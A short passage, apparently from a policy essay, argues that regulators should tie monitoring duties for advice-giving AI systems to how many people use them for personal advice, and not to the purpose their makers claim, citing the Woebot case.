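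Regulators could keep the heavier controls, including trials and a gatekeeper, for systems intended to treat an illness or change a habit. But that would repeat the Woebot problem by rewarding companies for not claiming either purpose. To avoid this, regulators would have to base the duty to monitor on how many people use a system for personal advice, whatever its maker says it is for.
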